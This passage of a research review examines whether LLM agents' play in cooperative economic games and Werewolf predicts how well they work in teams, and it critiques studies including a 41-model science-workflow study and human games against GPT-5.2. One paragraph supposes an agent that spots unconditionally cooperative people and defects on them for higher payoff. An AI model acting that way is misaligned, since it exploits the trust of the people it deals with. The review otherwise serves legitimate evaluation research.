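A stronger model may gain less from profiles. In a preliminary test with OpenAI's o3, villagers won 99% of Werewolf games without profiles and 97% with them. With profiles, o3's coding task score rose from 51.4 to 52.4, while its coordination score fell from 85.2 to 81.3. The Werewolf win rate was already near the maximum without profiles, so the result can't show whether they would help o3 in a harder game.

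### Why this is not a test of the games as predictors

ETI improved results in both the small games and some of the team tasks. This is good evidence for the method, since a prompt that worked only in the Stag Hunt would have little practical use. But these gains don't show that a model's score in the games predicts how well it will work in a team.

To find out whether better players also make better teammates, researchers need to test several models with different game scores. Only Qwen3-8B took part in both of Abdurahman and colleagues' experiments, so the results can't show whether scores in the two experiments rise and fall together.

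The two experiments also measured different things. Most team tasks had no right answers about a partner's intent and ability, because the partners were language models with no fixed settings. Werewolf comes closest to having them, since each player is assigned to a side. But a werewolf's hidden side does not show how often it cooperates, and a skilled werewolf may cooperate visibly for most of the game.

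### Forty-one models in groups and science teams

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) used many more models and came closer to testing whether play in games predicts team performance. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, they had 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six economic games and then analyse data in teams.

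In these games, language models played each other, usually in two groups of five, rather than playing one-on-one against a script. Results are reported model by model, so the players in each game were probably copies of one model. The researchers did not set the other players' intent or ability, and they measured how the models behaved, not whether the models judged their partners correctly.

Two of the games are similar to the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma but larger. In the Weakest-Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own. Everyone earns 10 if all choose 10, but a player who chooses 10 loses 10 if anyone else chooses 0. In the common-pool game, ten players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever remains triples, and the players share it equally. Taking one more token always earns a player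 a net 0.7, but if everyone takes 10, each ends up with 10 instead of the 30 they would have had if no one took any.

A third version of this kind lets players pay to fine members of their own group who take too much from the pool. In Collective Risk, players must jointly contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing their savings. The O-Ring game multiplies team members' contributions, so one very poor contribution ruins the team's output. In Public Goods, each player divides ten tokens among themselves, their group and everyone.

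In the practical test, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on a synthetic dataset, drawing on a shared budget. The first team prepared the data, the second built a model, the third evaluated it, and the fourth wrote the report. The data came from tasks such as detecting faults in industrial sensors or changes in an ecosystem, and the researchers knew the correct findings. GPT-5.4 mini rated each report's accuracy, quality and completeness. The study covered 17,388 runs under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

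The next table shows how each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each game measure. The estimates control for model size, whether the model was a reasoning version, and scores on three standard benchmarks.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in Weakest-Link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution in Collective Risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
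| Amount withdrawn in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Amount taken when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to the group in Public Goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Only the O-Ring measure is associated in the same direction with all three outcomes, which are report accuracy, completeness and quality. Models that put more effort into Weakest-Link wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in Public Goods wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The paper's summary, that models which coordinate well in games do better on all three outcomes, is therefore too simple.

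### How much the 41-model study can support

The O-Ring result is consistent but hard to interpret. Players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work, so withdrawing more means investing more but also leaving less for others. If everyone withdraws the same amount, the project fails at 5 units each and succeeds at 6, and anything more is wasted. Kumar and colleagues describe the models that did worse as greedy in some places and disengaged in others, which are opposite faults. A straight-line relationship can't distinguish them because it doesn't show whether models did badly by withdrawing more than 6 units or fewer.

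The large, opposite figures for the two common-pool games should also be read with caution. The games differ only in whether players can punish each other, so most AI models probably behaved similarly in both. When two measures are nearly the same, a statistical analysis can give one a large positive effect and the other a large negative one, even though neither means much alone. The researchers interpret the contrast as sensitivity to punishment, but directly measuring how much each AI model changed its behaviour between the games would test that idea better.

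Some small models may simply have preferred large numbers. Models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B chose almost maximum effort in Weakest-Link, took almost the maximum from the common pool, and contributed about 9 tokens a round in Collective Risk, when about 1 would have been enough. These models would look cooperative if tested only on Weakest-Link, but selfish if tested only on the common-pool game.

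The margins of error are also probably too narrow. There were 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, but only 41 models, each with one typical value per game. Kumar and colleagues' published equation has no term for other lasting differences between models, so it treats further runs of the same model much like evidence from new models, although those runs add little evidence about the link between games and teamwork. A better check would be to leave out a whole family of models, fit the equation to the rest, and predict how the missing family performs.

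The shared budget, which is supposed to connect the games to the science tasks, may rarely have mattered. At the simulation's prices, a run with the median numbers of input and output tokens cost about $0.15, while budgets ranged from $0.50 to $10. Consistent with this, larger budgets had no detectable effect on any outcome. The teams did depend on one another's work, but most weren't competing for scarce money the way players compete for tokens in a common pool.

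Accuracy was also hard to judge. On a sample of the same results, GPT-5.4 mini gave an average accuracy score of 0.255, while a second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave 0.395. The two models' accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.88 for their quality scores. The association between games and accuracy is small and is based on the least reliable of the three ratings.

The researchers claim only that game scores predict performance on the science tasks, not that they cause it. Prompting agents to think about other players' beliefs moved them closer to the best group outcome in the games. In the science tasks, the same prompt improved completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. So even if game scores help in choosing between models, raising a model's score won't necessarily improve its scientific work.

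How much time the games save depends on what they replace. In their introduction, Kumar and colleagues report median savings of 67-fold in time and 38-fold in tokens. They later report that playing all six games once takes 1.5 minutes and one science run takes 10.4 minutes, which is about a sevenfold saving. They recommend about 20 repetitions of the games for a reliable profile, which would take roughly as long as three science runs. The games still save time if the alternative is hundreds of runs for every model, but not if a few trials of the real task would answer the question.

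### People playing GPT-5.2

Conversation can change the outcome of a game even if the AI's own behaviour hardly changes. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Each person played seven games, either with other participants or with GPT-5.2, which had no memory of previous games. Those who played GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI.

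Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Some participants couldn't talk to the AI, some could chat with it before each game, and others could chat with it before every round. The pairs of people could also chat before every round.

| Partner and opportunity to talk | Rounds in which both cooperated |
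|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 69.0% |

Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one conversation before the game, and 85% with a conversation before every round. GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round, with or without chat. Only 50–65% of participants did so without chat, depending on the game.

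A scripted test of GPT-5.2's willingness to cooperate could not have predicted this difference, because most of it came from the people. The AI's willingness could do little good for either side unless they believed it would cooperate. Experience seems to have helped, as joint cooperation without chat rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, but a single conversation was faster and more effective.

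People may also trust an AI more than they trust each other. When they could chat before every round, about 40% of participants playing GPT-5.2 fitted a strategy of always cooperating, compared with 15% of those playing a person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against people, at 40%, but didn't appear against the AI. These estimates are uncertain because the AI rarely defected first, so many participants never had a reason to retaliate.

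If some of them would have cooperated whatever happened, an agent that recognised this could defect and earn 37 points a round from them instead of 30. Better inference would then make an agent that was unwilling to cooperate a worse partner. Threats might not deter it, since participants kept almost all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

The comparison between AI and human partners has limits. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with each other, but this gap was not statistically clear in the last three games. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 with each other, to allow for the AI's slower replies, and the sessions took place at different universities. Anwar and Georgalos also did not test pairs of people without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talk matters more with an AI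 than with a person. Its clearest result is that talk greatly increased cooperation with the same AI.

### Personality ratings and play

Another way to predict an agent's play is to have its personality rated. In *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, which has not been peer reviewed, Huang and Hadfi gave agents different personalities by adding descriptive adjectives to their prompts. The agents completed a 50-item personality questionnaire about themselves, and other agents completed it about them after a series of conversations. Pairs of agents then played five games, including the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds each.

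The personality ratings predicted little of the agents' behavior. Observer-rated agreeableness, the best single predictor in the text, accounted for 9.7% of the variation in how often agents forgave a partner and 8.7% in how often they cooperated. Self-rated extraversion accounted for 4.8% of the variation in cooperation. Self-ratings and observers' ratings together accounted for more variation than either alone, but adding measures to a regression can't worsen its fit to the data used to build it, and the paper describes no test on new agents.

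Part of the problem is that the best choice depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt that Huang and Hadfi used, a shared stag is worth 9 points, while hunting hare earns 8 if the other player hunts stag and 7 if not. An agent should hunt stag only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its partner will too, so a perfectly agreeable agent might sensibly hunt hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, playing safe would leave a cooperative partner with nothing.

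Predicting people's behaviour from one situation to another is also difficult. Harris and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.30 between people's traits and their behaviour, which would account for 9% of the variation, much like the best result for the agents. Although that figure isn't specific to economic games, it gives a reason to doubt that a single laboratory game for small stakes would reveal how generous or reliable someone is at work, where they have a reputation to protect and know the people involved.

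### Small games, richer tests and a study of both

Small games are cheap to run, give exact measurements, and let researchers isolate a fault. If an agent keeps hunting stag with a partner that always fails, researchers can check whether it misjudged the partner or chose badly. By contrast, when a coding team produces a broken program, the cause could be a bad plan, a misunderstood message, a weak programmer, or a good programmer who was given the wrong job. Researchers may need to read thousands of lines of conversation to find the cause, and may still disagree.

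Richer tests include factors that decide many real outcomes, such as conversation and deception. One conversation raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, far more than most changes to a payoff table would be expected to. In Werewolf, an agent must judge partners who have a reason to mislead it. A trial of a particular job is better evidence than a game for choosing an agent to do that job, but a game may be more useful for finding out why the agent failed.

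Researchers could test whether game scores predict teamwork by running the same models in games and on teams. They would first score each model against scripted opponents on how well it judges their intent and ability, which moves it chooses, and how willing it is to cooperate when no goal is stated. They would then place the same versions of the models on coding teams with partners whose intent and ability the researchers had also set.

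Such partners could be more complex than simple programs. To control ability, the researchers could start with working code and insert a fault with probability 1 − c before the partner submits it. To control intent, they could make the partner work on the team's task with probability w and otherwise pursue a private goal that earns the partner credit. The agent would decide whom to give work to, whose code to check and when to offer help, and would answer the same questions about its partners as in the games. In some teams the partners would talk honestly, and in others they would lie about what they had done.

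Testing the same models in scripted games and on real teams would show which scores carry over. A model might judge its partners' ability equally well in both settings but fail to assign work sensibly, or it might cooperate with silent scripts but neglect its teammates. Researchers should control for general ability, since a model that is good at everything will do well on both tests. They should also predict the results of new model families before testing them, because an equation that fits the models already tested may not fit new ones.

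Finding enough models for the study would be difficult. If the true correlation between game scores and teamwork were 0.3, the study would need about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 41 models, the correlation would have to be about 0.42 for the same chance of detection. Models from one family share training data and methods, so they count as fewer independent cases. Researchers with access to a model's training could add cases by training copies of it to judge partners better and checking whether those copies also become better teammates. That would test whether the skill itself improves teamwork, which a correlation across existing models can't establish.
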